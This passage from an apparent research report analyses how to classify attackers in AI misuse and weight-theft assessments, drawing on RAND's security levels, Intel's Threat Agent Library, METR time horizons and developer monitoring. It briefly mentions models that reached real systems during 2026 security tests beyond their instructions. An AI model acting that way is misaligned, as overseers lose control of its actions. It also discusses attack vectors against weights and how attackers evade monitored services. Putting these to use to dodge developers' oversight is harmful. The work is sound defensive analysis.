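| OC1 | – | 4 | $250 |
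| OC2 | 10 times | 20 | $500 |
| OC3 (syndicate) | 100 times | 800 | $1,250 |
| OC4 | 10 times | 24,000 | about $420 |
| OC5 | 100 times | 960,000 | about $1,040 |

OC2, like OC1, is one person, but with better training, ten times the money and about five times as long. From OC2 to OC3, the budget grows a hundredfold and the labour fortyfold. From OC3 to OC4, labour grows thirtyfold but the budget only tenfold, so an OC4 operation has less money per day of work than a lone OC2 hacker.

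A state team is unlikely to be that short of money. More plausibly, much of what it uses does not come out of the operation's budget. RAND warns against judging states by the full price of an attack, such as the $500,000 someone might estimate for a way to break into the Chrome browser. A state that already maintains a stock of such tools pays little extra to use one again. The budget figures for OC4 and OC5 are therefore misleading unless the assessor also considers the infrastructure.

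### From expert opinion to security levels

RAND based the levels and much of its later analysis on interviews with 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, six worked on information security for governments and six for industry, four were independent AI experts, and two specialised in insider threats. RAND also listed 38 attack vectors, methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights, ranging from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. The experts judged how feasible each vector was for an operation at each OC level, and RAND combined their answers into scores from 1 (up to a 20% chance of success) to 5 (more than 80%). The table gives the scores for five vectors and an average calculated from all 38.

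| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking staff) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual unknown vulnerabilities | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Direct physical access to sensitive systems | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Getting an agent hired by the target | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Average of all 38 vectors | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 4.2 |

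The averages follow the same pattern as the resources, with OC1 and OC2 close together and the largest jump between OC2 and OC3.

These scores are the experts' opinions. The experts agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and more about ordinary hacking than about spying, bribery or physical break-ins. Most commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND suspects that the scores are, if anything, too low, because the public learns of only some attacks. Many of the national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the most heavily resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

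RAND then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A system at SL1 to SL4 can probably withstand operations at the OC level with the same number. RAND claims less for SL5, which "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations. To assign a protective measure to a level, RAND looked for the lowest OC level that scored above 1 on the relevant attack, then adjusted the result in further rounds with the experts. At SL2, for example, a developer keeps its weights only on servers, not on laptops. At SL3 it adds a programme against insider threats, and at SL4 it uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the system that stores the weights.

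### What a score assumes

RAND scored the attacks as if the victim were an average technology company with only the protection that everyone has, roughly SL1. If an attack was meant to defeat a particular defence, such as tamper-resistant hardware, RAND assumed the victim had that defence. An attack counted as a success if it directly advanced the theft, even if the attacker still needed other steps to reach the weights. A developer with better security than SL1 should therefore expect many of the attacks to be harder than their scores suggest.

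The experts also had to consider whether the attacker would be willing to go ahead, given the cost and risk, so what looks like a measure of capability also slightly reflects intent. Military takeover scores only 1 at OC4 and 2 at OC5, presumably because few states would invade an AI company for its weights, even if their armies could get past the guards.

RAND describes the attacker behind a score in two ways that do not quite agree. A note to the scores refers to "a single arbitrary actor" from the level. In its longer explanation, RAND says each score represents whichever attacker in the level is most capable of that attack. The difference matters most at OC3, where a syndicate is probably best at finding vulnerabilities and an insider is best at getting into the server room. If the longer explanation is right, the OC3 scores describe a composite attacker with both strengths, which few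 real operations would match.

The risk can also be high when the score is low, because each score applies to a single operation. Far more people could mount an OC1 operation than an OC5 operation, and the scores don't reflect how many will try.

### Syndicates and insiders at the same level

RAND acknowledges that attackers differ in funding, expertise, workforce, prior access and infrastructure, and that it compressed all of these into one scale. It did so because developers and policymakers wanted to match increasingly capable models with increasingly strict security, which requires levels in a fixed order. RAND advises readers to choose the level that best fits the operation they have in mind and to adapt their security where the level does not fit.

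RAND's levels fit real attackers least well at OC3, which groups a disgruntled researcher with a ten-person crime syndicate. The two have almost nothing in common as attackers, but RAND put them together because robust protection against either requires a similar level of investment. The necessary measures overlap only in part, so SL3 includes both sets. Because the grouping is based on defenders' investment, it helps a company plan its security spending but is of little use for judging what either attacker can do.

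The grouping puts attackers who lack skill together with attackers who lack access, and that difference matters most in a misuse assessment. A model that writes attack code would give the water company's technician, who already has the passwords, the missing skill, but it would not give the ransom gang the passwords. A researcher measuring uplift "at OC3" would not know whether to recruit ten professional hackers or one employee with a login.

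RAND's scale is also cumulative, so each level includes the capacities of all lower levels. This is reasonable for skill and money, but for access it implies that an OC4 team can do whatever a disgruntled senior researcher can, although the team would first have to recruit or plant such a person. RAND's scores give an OC4 team a 40–60% chance of getting an agent hired and a 60–80% chance of succeeding through bribery. Direct physical access scores 3 at both OC3 and OC4, as one would expect if the insider determines the OC3 score. A syndicate on another continent would have no advantage over a state in gaining physical access. Insiders differ so much in position and opportunity that researchers have separate typologies for them, which a single level cannot replace.

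Because of this grouping, RAND also leaves insiders out of the attackers that SL2 should stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A developer that chose SL2 because it expected only external OC2 hackers would have prepared for the wrong attacker if one of its own engineers copied the weights.

### Secrets small enough to overhear

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extends RAND's framework to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. It keeps the five OC definitions unchanged and lists 44 attack vectors, six of them new, including elicitation (drawing a secret out of someone) and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Weights fill large files, but participants in the researchers' workshop pointed out that a valuable insight could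 leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Several attacks are feasible even at OC1, including using exposed passwords, exploiting badly configured systems, tricking staff, learning secrets from former employees and tampering with outside software that a developer uses. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that these attacks succeed mainly because of human and process failures on the defender's side. For example, an attacker doesn't need a large budget to use a password that an employee has posted in public.

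The result for outside software is very different from RAND's in 2024, when experts gave OC1 a score of 1 for attacks through outside code that a developer builds into its own. Such attacks may have become much easier in two years, but the researchers also changed the method. The 20 experts in the newer study gave yes-or-no ratings, which the researchers pooled and converted to a five-point scale. Pooled ratings reflect how many experts consider an attack feasible more than how likely it is to succeed. If all 20 agreed that an attack was feasible but had only a 15% chance of success, it could score 5 by the newer method and 1 by the older one.

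Attackers also need resources to use what they steal. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a stolen training method is valuable only to someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent to apply it, though a thief without these could sell it. Stolen weights can be used at once. According to RAND, someone who has them needs only the model's architecture, which is harder to keep secret than the weights, and computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words) for the models of the time. Stealing a model can therefore require much greater resources than misusing it.

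### Why likely users and likely thieves differ

Google DeepMind relies on this difference when deciding how well to protect models that could help with CBRN weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 17 April 2026) repeats the argument that the attackers who would probably gain the most, those with low to medium resources, are unlikely to pose as serious a threat of theft as RAND's OC3 groups.

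The two populations differ because building a weapon and stealing a model require different things. A model's advice on weapons is most useful to people who lack the knowledge it provides. Stealing the weights requires skilled hackers or an insider. A terrorist group with $1 million and two biology graduates has an OC3 budget but might not manage even an OC1 cyberattack. A crime syndicate with ten experienced hackers has a much better chance of stealing the model, but unless it wants a weapon, its only gain is a model to sell.

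Google DeepMind does not put a figure on "low to medium". If the phrase means anyone with fewer resources than an OC3 group, the argument is true almost by definition. If it includes a group with $1 million, the argument depends on the group having no hackers. RAND lists "well-resourced terrorist organizations" among its examples of OC3, so some groups could belong to both populations.

A larger weakness is that an OC3 group could steal the weights and pass them to attackers who could not have stolen them. According to RAND, one leading model, and possibly a second, had already leaked irretrievably by 2024.

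Google DeepMind seems to have taken this possibility more seriously in 2026. The previous version of its policy, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), recommended SL2 for these models. The new version hardly changes the sentence about OC3 groups, but it recommends "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers other than states. These include background checks, a dedicated insider-risk team and tests in which specialists imitate advanced attackers. RAND put insiders and well-resourced criminals in OC3. The argument about who gains most may still explain why Google DeepMind does not recommend full SL3, but it does not explain why the company now goes beyond SL2.

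### Budgets and deadlines in a test

RAND designed its levels to describe what a defender must withstand. To assess misuse, an assessor would need the same components to describe an attacker who is getting help from a model. Money is the easiest component to use this way, because an attacker with $1,000 still has $1,000 after gaining access to a model, although the money may buy much more.

In an automated test, much of the budget turns into attempts. If an attacker has a budget B, each attempt costs c, and each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

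P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^(B/c)

Suppose that an attempt costs $20 and succeeds once in a thousand tries. OC1's $1,000 pays for 50 attempts, which give about a 5% chance of at least one success. OC2's $10,000 pays for 500 attempts and raises the chance to about 39%. OC3's $1 million pays for 50,000 attempts, which makes at least one success almost certain. A developer that reports only the success rate for 50 attempts has tested for an OC1 budget, even if its policy mentions professional hackers. These probabilities are too high if the attempts are not independent. For example, a model that lacks a necessary piece of knowledge may fail all 50,000 times for the same reason.

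Developers could write such budgets into their policies. The 2026 version of Google DeepMind's policy includes inference compute, the computing power used to run a trained model, among the resources its tests should supply in amounts appropriate to the threat. The 2025 version mentioned only the software around the model and "other augmentations". Neither version gives an amount, so an outside reader cannot tell which attacker's budget the testers assumed.

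Time is also easy to set, because researchers can stop a trial after four days or four weeks, but it needs two entries because models and people use time differently. If one attempt takes six hours and the attacker runs one at a time, four days allow for 16 attempts. If the attacker runs 50 copies of the model at once, 50 attempts take six hours and the deadline hardly matters. The deadline matters more for work that extra copies can't speed up, such as growing a culture in a laboratory or waiting for an employee to open an email.

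An assessor should keep these components separate because some attackers don't fit neatly into any of RAND's levels. The developer Magic, for example, describes an attacker who is a talented undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. That is about the time and money of an OC3 syndicate, but the student works alone and presumably has less experience than RAND's OC2 hacker.

### Agents in place of staff

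RAND's headcounts rise from one person to 1,000. They measure how much work an operation can do, and until recently getting more work done required more people. AI agents have weakened this link between headcount and output.

The evaluation organisation METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months.

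Twenty-seven hours is between three and four working days, roughly the labour in an entire OC1 operation. METR's comparison group is also more skilled than RAND's amateur. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the human times are professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average. An OC2 operation takes about 160 hours of work by the same count as before. If the trend continued, a public model would reach that length about nine months after the November results. (This is arithmetic, and a weak forecast. It assumes that METR's tasks resemble cyberattacks, and it ignores safeguards.)

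METR's time measure suits intruders better than employees. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that takes two hours for someone with little or no prior context, such as a new hire, not for someone who already knows the project. An attacker who has just broken into an unfamiliar network is in the same position as the new hire. An insider already knows the systems and may need much less time than METR's figures imply.

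The exact horizons are uncertain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But if METR's human times have a systematic error as large as the differences between individuals, the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62. Horizons near the top of METR's range have been hard to measure before. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's older tasks had become too easy to separate the best models.

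Equal multiples of human time are not always equal steps in difficulty for AI either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Progress from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside this range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with each multiple of human time, so the finding casts more doubt on comparisons with early models than on comparisons among current ones.

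An OC3 syndicate has about 6,400 hours of work available, far more than any measured time horizon. But its members divide the work into smaller tasks, and an attacker can do the same with copies of a model. One copy can search for exposed passwords while others test them or write code, and each of these jobs may fit within 27 hours. That still leaves the work of dividing up the operation, noticing which parts have failed and deciding what to do next.

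Models are weaker at this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models improve fastest on tasks where a computer can check the answer, as it often can in hacking, for example by testing whether a password works. In a weapons programme, a team may work for months before it learns that an early decision was wrong. Agents are therefore likely to replace more of the staff of a cyber operation than of a weapons programme.

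AI agents replace some professions before others. RAND's OC4 team includes people who recruit informants and people who enter buildings, and 12 of the 38 attack vectors involve physical access or human intelligence. An agent might write a convincing bribe offer, but somebody still has to plant a device in the office. The number of people on the team therefore still limits this kind of work.

### Recording resources for a misuse assessment

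Agents also make money and people harder to separate. Suppose an agent does an hour's worth of skilled work for $5. An attacker with OC1's $1,000 could then buy 200 hours, or five working weeks, which is slightly more labour than the estimate for OC2. The attacker's budget and infrastructure would still be at OC1.

RAND's definitions can accommodate this case, because an operation belongs to a level if it is comparable to what the stated people could do. If one person with agents achieves as much as RAND's OC2 hacker, the operation is at OC2. But the level, like a single rating for skill, does not show how much of the result came from the model. An assessor could write "OC1 without AI, comparable to OC2 with this model" and treat the difference as uplift. That would help to show a large change, but the levels are too far apart to show a smaller one. The OC3 budget limit is a hundred times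 the OC2 limit, so a model could make an operation many times more productive without moving it up a level.

Recording the components separately is more useful. Zhang's taxonomy for AI misuse has separate entries for financial capacity, time horizon (here the attacker's own time), organisational capacity and operational infrastructure, alongside technical sophistication and prior knowledge of the field. Zhang wants developers to fix these values before a test begins, as medical researchers fix their analysis plans before a trial. That would prevent a developer from choosing the attacker after seeing the result. An entry for people should count those who do what AI agents cannot, such as laboratory work or face-to-face recruitment, and the cost of running agents should go in the budget.

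Testers can apply RAND's budget and time criteria to AI misuse. Headcount applies only in part, and less well to cyberattacks than to weapons. RAND's description of the people is also specific to its purpose, because ten experienced security professionals would be of little use to a group that needs a virologist.

Evidence that these resources change the harm is weaker than RAND's precise figures suggest. The scores rise steeply from OC1 to OC5, but they are expert judgements about stealing weights, and because the scale is cumulative, they should never fall from one level to the next. The attack agents that the NCSC observed in autumn 2026 cost little to run at scale, so a small budget probably prevents fewer people from carrying out cyberattacks than it did when RAND drew up the levels. Attackers seeking biological or chemical weapons still have to spend part of their money on equipment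 and materials, and better advice from a model does not lower the price of equipment such as a fermenter.

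## Intent, limits and concealment: Intel's Threat Agent Library and similar profiles

The Defense Science Board's tiers and RAND's levels mainly describe what attackers can do. Neither scheme has a separate entry for what attackers want, which laws they would break or how much they mind being detected. Intel built a library of typical attackers that covers all three, and *Threat Agent Library Helps Identify Information Security Risks* (Casey, 2007) explains how it works.

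Intel started the project in 2005 because its risk managers could not agree on what basic terms meant. People used "hacker" for almost anyone who broke into a computer, and their interpretations of "spy" varied widely. Intel's team also wanted to counter the "TV news effect", in which too much of the security budget goes to defending against the most publicised attackers. Nearly two dozen senior specialists, from fields such as computer security, physical security and law enforcement, contributed hundreds of hours. The library therefore rests largely on expert judgement, as RAND's scores do.

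### Eight attributes

Casey calls the library's dimensions "attributes" and gives each a short list of values.

| Attribute | What it describes | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether the person means to cause harm | hostile; non-hostile |
| Access | Where the person starts from | internal; external |
| Outcome | What the person hopes to achieve | theft; business advantage; technical advantage; damage; embarrassment |
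| Limits | How far the person will go in breaking the law | code of conduct; legal; minor law-breaking; major law-breaking |
| Resources | The kind of organisation behind the person | individual; club; contest; team; organisation; government |
| Skill | Training or expertise | none; minimal; operational; adept |
| Objective | What the person does to the asset | copy; destroy; injure; take; don't care |
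| Visibility | How much the person wants to hide | overt; covert; clandestine; don't care |

The strictest value for limits applies to people such as auditors, who follow a professional code as well as the law. The third value covers activists who trespass or commit minor vandalism, and the fourth covers attackers who would commit serious crimes, including extreme violence. For visibility, an overt attacker lets the victim know who is responsible before or during the attack. The victim of a covert attack soon notices it but doesn't learn who did it, and a clandestine attacker tries to hide the attack as well.

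"Intent" in Intel's library covers only whether someone means harm, which is narrower than the word's usual meaning. The library splits what an attacker means to bring about into "objective" and "outcome". For example, a competitor who copies a chip design has "copy" as an objective and "technical advantage" as an outcome.

Casey counts 22 archetypes, but the library's tables list only 21. Eighteen are hostile and three cause harm unintentionally. Twelve of the 21 have the highest skill level, so skill does little to distinguish them. Visibility distinguishes them better because seven are clandestine, six are overt, five are covert and three have no fixed preference.

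### The Mobster

The Mobster, one of the hostile archetypes, runs an organised crime group. The Mobster has external access, wants to steal and has no regard for the law (major law-breaking). The group has an organisation's resources and an adept level of skill. Its objective is to take things, such as processors that it can easily resell on the black market. Its visibility is covert, which suits a thief of physical goods, because the company will notice that the processors are gone but need not find out who has them.

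Casey classes the Mobster as external, but notes that crime groups often plant or recruit insiders and might blackmail an employee with personal problems. A group that starts outside an organization may therefore gain inside access, which the eight values don't show.

Casey strongly advises risk managers to choose attributes first and look up archetypes afterwards, because people have preconceptions about the archetypes' names. For example, if someone damaged equipment that only insiders could reach, the manager would first choose internal access. If the site also had untrained staff and a high accident rate, the best match would be the Untrained Employee, whom a manager looking for hackers would probably have overlooked.

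In one manufacturing project, the library shortened a risk assessment by an estimated 30%, mainly because participants spent less time agreeing on definitions. Casey gives no comparable figure for accuracy. Shostack (2014), in *Threat Modeling*, is more sceptical about lists of archetypes, because people easily end up arguing about what each one can do. For instance, a team might agree to consider a terrorist and then disagree about whether a state has given the terrorist access to its laboratories. The team could use Intel's fixed values to settle the argument, but only if everyone accepted them.

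### What 22 archetypes leave out

Multiplying the numbers of values in the table gives the number of possible profiles:

2 × 2 × 5 × 4 × 6 × 4 × 5 × 4 = 38,400

Intel's rules exclude many combinations of resources and skill, because each level of resources implies a minimum level of skill. An individual can have any of the four skill levels, but a club must have at least minimal skill, and a contest (a short-lived group that forms to achieve one goal) or a team must be at least operational. Organisations and governments must be adept. This leaves 13 of the 24 combinations and 20,800 possible profiles, or about 950 for each archetype.

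The ratio exaggerates the gap somewhat. Intel treats an archetype's skill, resources and limits as maximums, so each archetype also represents weaker versions of itself, and some archetypes have several outcomes or objectives. Casey also deliberately left out most combinations. Assessors worried about internal spies had often considered dozens of combinations of money and skill, which could add days or weeks to an assessment.

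This shortcut is riskier when attackers can use AI. Intel's specialists built the archetypes from attackers they knew about, and some combinations of attributes may have been rare only because people who fit them lacked the skill to attack. The link between resources and skill is also weaker. It held when larger organisations reliably had experts and an individual might have no expertise. Anyone with a capable model and no effective safeguards can probably copy and use existing techniques, which is all that "minimal" skill requires.

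Casey expected an archetype's attributes to stay generally stable while the threat it posed rose and fell, so Intel reviewed its threat ratings every six months. Skill is no longer stable in this way, because a new model can suddenly change what an attacker can do. Limits are more stable. An activist who would trespass but never hurt anyone has no obvious reason to become violent after gaining access to a model, so an assessor can enter the same value for limits with and without AI. An assessor can also use limits to decide whom to count in a risk estimate, for example by leaving this activist out of an estimate for biological weapons. But Casey defines limits mainly through examples and offers no data on how well they predict behaviour.

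### Motive, left out and then added

Intel left motive out of the 2007 library because its team believed a company would defend itself the same way whether an attacker wanted fame or money. *Understanding Cyberthreat Motivations to Improve Defense* (Casey, 2015) reports that the team changed its mind once it began using the archetypes to plan defences.

One reason was that motive narrows the likely targets. Mobsters mostly take what they can easily turn into cash, while attackers who want notoriety ignore anything the public would not notice. Motive also affects how long an attack lasts. A spy who believes in a cause may work quietly for years, but a vandal looking for excitement soon loses interest. A company can sometimes act on the motive itself, for example by offering a disgruntled employee counselling before any harm is done. Casey adds that non-technical colleagues understand a risk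 more easily if they know why someone would attack.

The team began with four motives and hoped that each archetype would need only one. It settled on ten: accidental, coercion, disgruntlement, dominance, ideology, notoriety, organisational gain, personal financial gain, personal satisfaction and unpredictable. Each archetype has one defining motive and can have several others.

The team was surprised by how much an organisation's motive could differ from its members' motives. The Mobster's defining motive is organisational gain and its second is dominance, but members of the group may take part for a share of the money or because someone is threatening them. A state may want dominance while the people who carry out its cyberattacks want a salary or enjoy the work. Casey argues that the organisation's motive determines the target and that the individual's motive strongly influences the harmful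 act. This might explain why earlier attempts to predict attacks from an organisation's motives had failed, but Casey describes none of those attempts.

AI agents could make this distinction less important. A gang that replaces some members with agents has fewer people to pay or threaten, and fewer who might refuse an order or go to the police. The leader's motive would then explain more of what the gang does.

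Attacker descriptions that Microsoft staff wrote between 1999 and 2003, which Shostack reprints, provide better evidence that motive is informative. The staff analysed FBI data on cyberattacks and found that the attackers clustered best by motive and skill. Each had four values, making 16 possible combinations, but the staff found only eight types of attacker. Motive and skill therefore seem to have been related, at least among attackers known to the FBI more than twenty years ago. That relationship may not hold if attackers now get some of their skill from an AI model.

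### What other schemes record

In a 2018 survey, Bodeau and colleagues compared Intel's library with many other schemes and found that none met all their needs. Four of the other schemes differ from Intel's mainly in how they treat intent and concealment.

Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) deliberately left motives and goals out of *Categorizing Threat*. They worked at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, and wanted to let intelligence agencies tell power companies how dangerous a group was without revealing secrets about it. An agency could assign the group to one of eight levels and share only the level. The levels combine resources (technical staff, knowledge and access) with commitment (intensity, stealth and time). Intensity is how much attackers will risk for their goal, up to prison or death.

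Duggan and colleagues state that none of these attributes inherently depends on another, but they list several dependencies. One is that groups with more technical staff necessarily have more knowledge. Their own matrix contradicts this, because a Level 7 group has tens of technical staff and low knowledge, while a Level 6 group has a few and medium knowledge. They also assume that very small groups will not have high intensity, since their members are unlikely to sacrifice themselves. A lone attacker who is willing to die would be a dangerous exception to miss.

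The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* from NIST, the US standards agency, rates attackers' capability, intent and targeting on separate scales. The intent scale covers both how much harm attackers want to do and how much they worry about detection. At the lowest level, attackers want to disrupt or deface systems and do not care about being detected. At the second-highest, they want to impede critical parts of an organisation's work and are very concerned about detection. At the top, they want to cripple or destroy a core function, and worry about revealing their methods only if that would hinder the attack. An attacker who wants to wreck a water company's pumps and doesn't mind being caught has the aims of the top level but the attitude to detection of the bottom one, and a single intent score cannot show both.

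STIX is a standard format for exchanging information about cyberattacks. In 2016, Casey offered Intel's work to the group developing STIX as a basis for describing attackers, in a message titled *Threat actor classification info for today's meeting*. By then the library had 23 archetypes, and its users included the US Department of Homeland Security. According to Bodeau and colleagues, STIX 2.0 adopted Intel's idea that an attacker can have several motives. It has fields for primary, secondary and personal motivations, along with goals, sophistication and resources. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021).

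The Bank of England's CBEST programme uses descriptions of attackers to plan realistic tests of financial firms' defences. When its analysts have enough intelligence, they describe the identity, motives, capabilities and usual methods of specific attackers. The programme is still in use, and the Bank of England (2025) calls it central to UK regulators' priorities for cyber resilience.

The table shows where each scheme puts the relevant information. For STIX it covers only the fields that Bodeau and colleagues mention.

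| Scheme | Aims and motives | Willingness to take risks or break the law | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel | intent, outcome, objective; motive since 2015 | limits | visibility |
| Sandia | none | intensity | stealth |
| NIST | intent, targeting | none | part of intent |
| STIX 2.0 | goals; primary, secondary and personal motivations | none | none |
| CBEST | identity, motivation, intention | evidence of sensitivity to risk | measures against discovery, listed under methods |

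### Wanting to hide and being able to

These schemes differ on whether concealment is something attackers want or something they can do. Intel's visibility attribute records what they want. Duggan and colleagues define stealth as an ability, yet list it under commitment, which is meant to measure willingness. A year later, Sandia National Laboratories' *Red Team Metrics v1.0* (2008) gave "detection unacceptable", a requirement of the attack, as an example of stealth. Bodeau and colleagues count concern for stealth as part of intent. On their scale, a one-off attacker has no concern for stealth, and the most persistent attackers may use counterintelligence to stay hidden for years.

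An assessor of AI misuse needs separate entries for an attacker's wish to hide and their ability to hide, because AI affects the two differently. Access to a model can change how well someone hides, but there is no clear reason why it would change how much they want to. Duggan and colleagues point out that spending money can reduce a group's stealth. For example, a group that hires an outside expert has to trust someone who might talk, a risk it avoids if it gets the same help from a model on its own computer. But the NCSC found in autumn 2026 that attackers' AI agents were noisy and easy to detect, so a model can also expose an attacker who would have been more careful working by hand.

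Intel's values are also limited when the attacker uses AI, because they describe what the victim learns during or after an attack, whereas the developer of a hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers, may see the preparations. Attackers who intend to claim responsibility are overt in Intel's terms but still need secrecy until the attack begins. An assessor should therefore record how much attackers want to hide during preparation separately from how much they want to hide afterwards.

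### Monitored services and downloadable models

An attacker's wish to hide during preparation should affect which model they choose. The developer of a hosted model can monitor requests, close accounts and report users to the police. An attacker can run a downloaded model on their own computer without anyone seeing how they use it, but that model may be less capable.

A simple calculation shows when secrecy is worth the loss of capability. Suppose a successful attack is worth V to the attacker, and the chance of success is h with the hosted model and d with the downloaded one. If the developer exposes the attacker with probability q, at a cost of C to the attacker, the hosted model is the better choice when

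(h − d) × V > q × C

Take invented values of 50% for h, 30% for d, 10% for q and 100 for V. The hosted model is then better for anyone who would lose less than 200 by being exposed. A teenager who risks only a closed account would choose it. An intelligence service might lose far more, because exposure could reveal its other operations, so it would choose the downloaded model. If downloadable models improved until d was 45%, the hosted model would be better only for attackers with less than 50 to lose. (The calculation assumes that exposure does not stop the attack. If it does, h should be lower.)

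An attacker who refuses to use any monitored service gets no direct uplift from a new hosted model, however capable, but could get a lot if the developer released the weights. A developer deciding whether to release them should therefore consider secretive attackers whom it could reasonably have left out when it assessed the hosted version.

Real attackers do not always fit these categories. The espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 used Claude Code, a hosted product, although one would expect spies to be secretive. The attackers may have thought the extra capability was worth the risk, or underestimated the chance that Anthropic would notice. Those whom the NCSC observed in autumn 2026 used cheap open models or bought access from illicit resellers. Either choice can help an attacker hide, but these attackers may have cared more about the low price. A reseller can keep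 the buyer's name from the developer, though the developer may still see the requests.

The evidence is also one-sided, because a developer's records can show that some secretive attackers use its service but not how many stay away. The same problem arises when a developer improves its monitoring and then sees less misuse. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for attackers who change their plans to get around a defence. Some attackers who disappear from the developer's records may have switched to another model, in which case total misuse has fallen by less than the records suggest.

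Concealment is still a useful dimension for AI misuse if the assessor separates an attacker's wish to stay hidden from the ability to do so. Testers can build the wish into a trial by giving one group of participants only models they can run themselves, or by removing participants when a monitor flags them. The evidence that this wish affects harm is weaker. The consequences of exposure give attackers a clear reason to care which model they use, but the few known cases do not show how often those consequences determine that choice.

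### Inferring intent from use

Developers have to infer from requests whether users mean harm, because they cannot count on an honest answer if they ask. Many requests are ambiguous. A penetration tester and a criminal, for example, may both ask for code that exploits the same flaw.

Rare attackers are hard to pick out even with an accurate monitor. Suppose one in 10,000 users is hostile, and the monitor flags 90% of hostile users and 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, it would flag 90 of the 100 hostile users and 9,999 innocent ones, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged users would be hostile. The developer would need further evidence before closing accounts, and an assessor could not treat the number of flagged users as a count of attackers.

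Intel's attributes help explain which parts of intent a developer can see. The objective is the easiest to identify and the motive is the hardest. An agent that copies or deletes files leaves a record, which shows the objective. The outcome the attacker wants is less clear, since someone might copy files to sell them, embarrass their owner or help a competitor.

Even the objective can mislead if the attacker is incompetent. In the JadePuffer ransomware case, someone who saw only the agent wiping a live database might have concluded that the attacker wanted destruction, but the ransom note suggested that the attacker wanted money. A developer should be cautious about inferring an attacker's plan from what a model did, particularly when the attacker did not understand the model's work.

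Intent may nevertheless become easier to observe as attackers delegate more work to hosted agents. A request for malicious code often does not reveal the target, but an agent moving through a network has to connect to real computers. Guru and colleagues found that the attackers Anthropic banned had shifted towards such live operations over the year. An attacker can still claim to be testing a client's network, but a developer can ask for proof of permission. None of this helps with models that run on the attacker's own computer.

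A model could also change how many people act on their intent. NIST does not expect attackers to attempt an attack if they know it is beyond their abilities, or if they do not expect it to achieve their aims. People who have wanted to cause harm for years might try for the first time because a model makes success seem possible. Uplift, as developers usually define it, measures only the chance of success, so it does not capture this effect.

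Suppose that 1,000 people want to carry out some attack, 1% of them try, and 1% of attempts succeed. The expected number of successful attacks is 0.1. If a model raises the success rate to 2% and the share who try to 3%, the expected number rises to 0.6. A trial would show that the model doubled the chance of success, but not that expected harm had increased sixfold. Even a useless model could lead more people to try if they believe it will help. Such attempts would often fail, but they could still hurt people.

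Intent has to enter through the risk estimate rather than a trial. It matters there because a capable person with no wish to attack adds nothing to the number of deliberate attacks. An assessor can state intent separately for the cases with and without AI, as long as the estimate also allows the number of attempts to change. But assessors have no reliable way to count the people who do want to attack. A developer's records are a poor basis for such a count because they miss people who use other models and people who have not yet tried.

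### Harm without hostile intent

Intel's three non-hostile archetypes do not intend harm. The Reckless Employee knowingly gets around safeguards to save time, the Untrained Employee makes mistakes, and the Information Partner fails to protect sensitive data that the company has shared. Casey points out that well-meaning but untrained employees can cause damage, and wants risk managers to assess them along with the attackers.

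Someone who gives an AI agent full access to a company's systems to avoid approving each step behaves like Intel's Reckless Employee. Guru and colleagues' example of an inexperienced user who accidentally creates a self-spreading attack with a coding agent matches the Untrained Employee. The models that reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026 fit these archetypes less well. The testers had not set out to attack those systems, but calling the testers reckless or untrained would leave out the models' part in what happened. Intel's archetypes are all people, so the library has no category for an AI agent that goes beyond its instructions.

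NIST puts accidents in a separate category and rates them by how far their effects spread, without considering the person's capability. That is reasonable when a mistake can do only as much damage as the person's access allows. AI agents weaken this assumption, because a user with no knowledge of security can now set off something that once took an expert to build. An assessment of accidents therefore has to consider the model's capability, but can ignore the user's motives.

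Accidents belong in a separate estimate because different safeguards prevent them. A warning, or a request for confirmation before an agent deletes a database, may be enough to stop someone who means no harm, but a hostile user would ignore the warning or confirm the deletion.

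## Access and position: how insider-threat research classifies attackers

Intel's library classifies access only as internal or external. This separates the water company's technician from the ransom gang, but it does not show how much of an advantage the technician's position provides. Researchers have collected thousands of cases involving insiders, many of whom had little skill and no budget.

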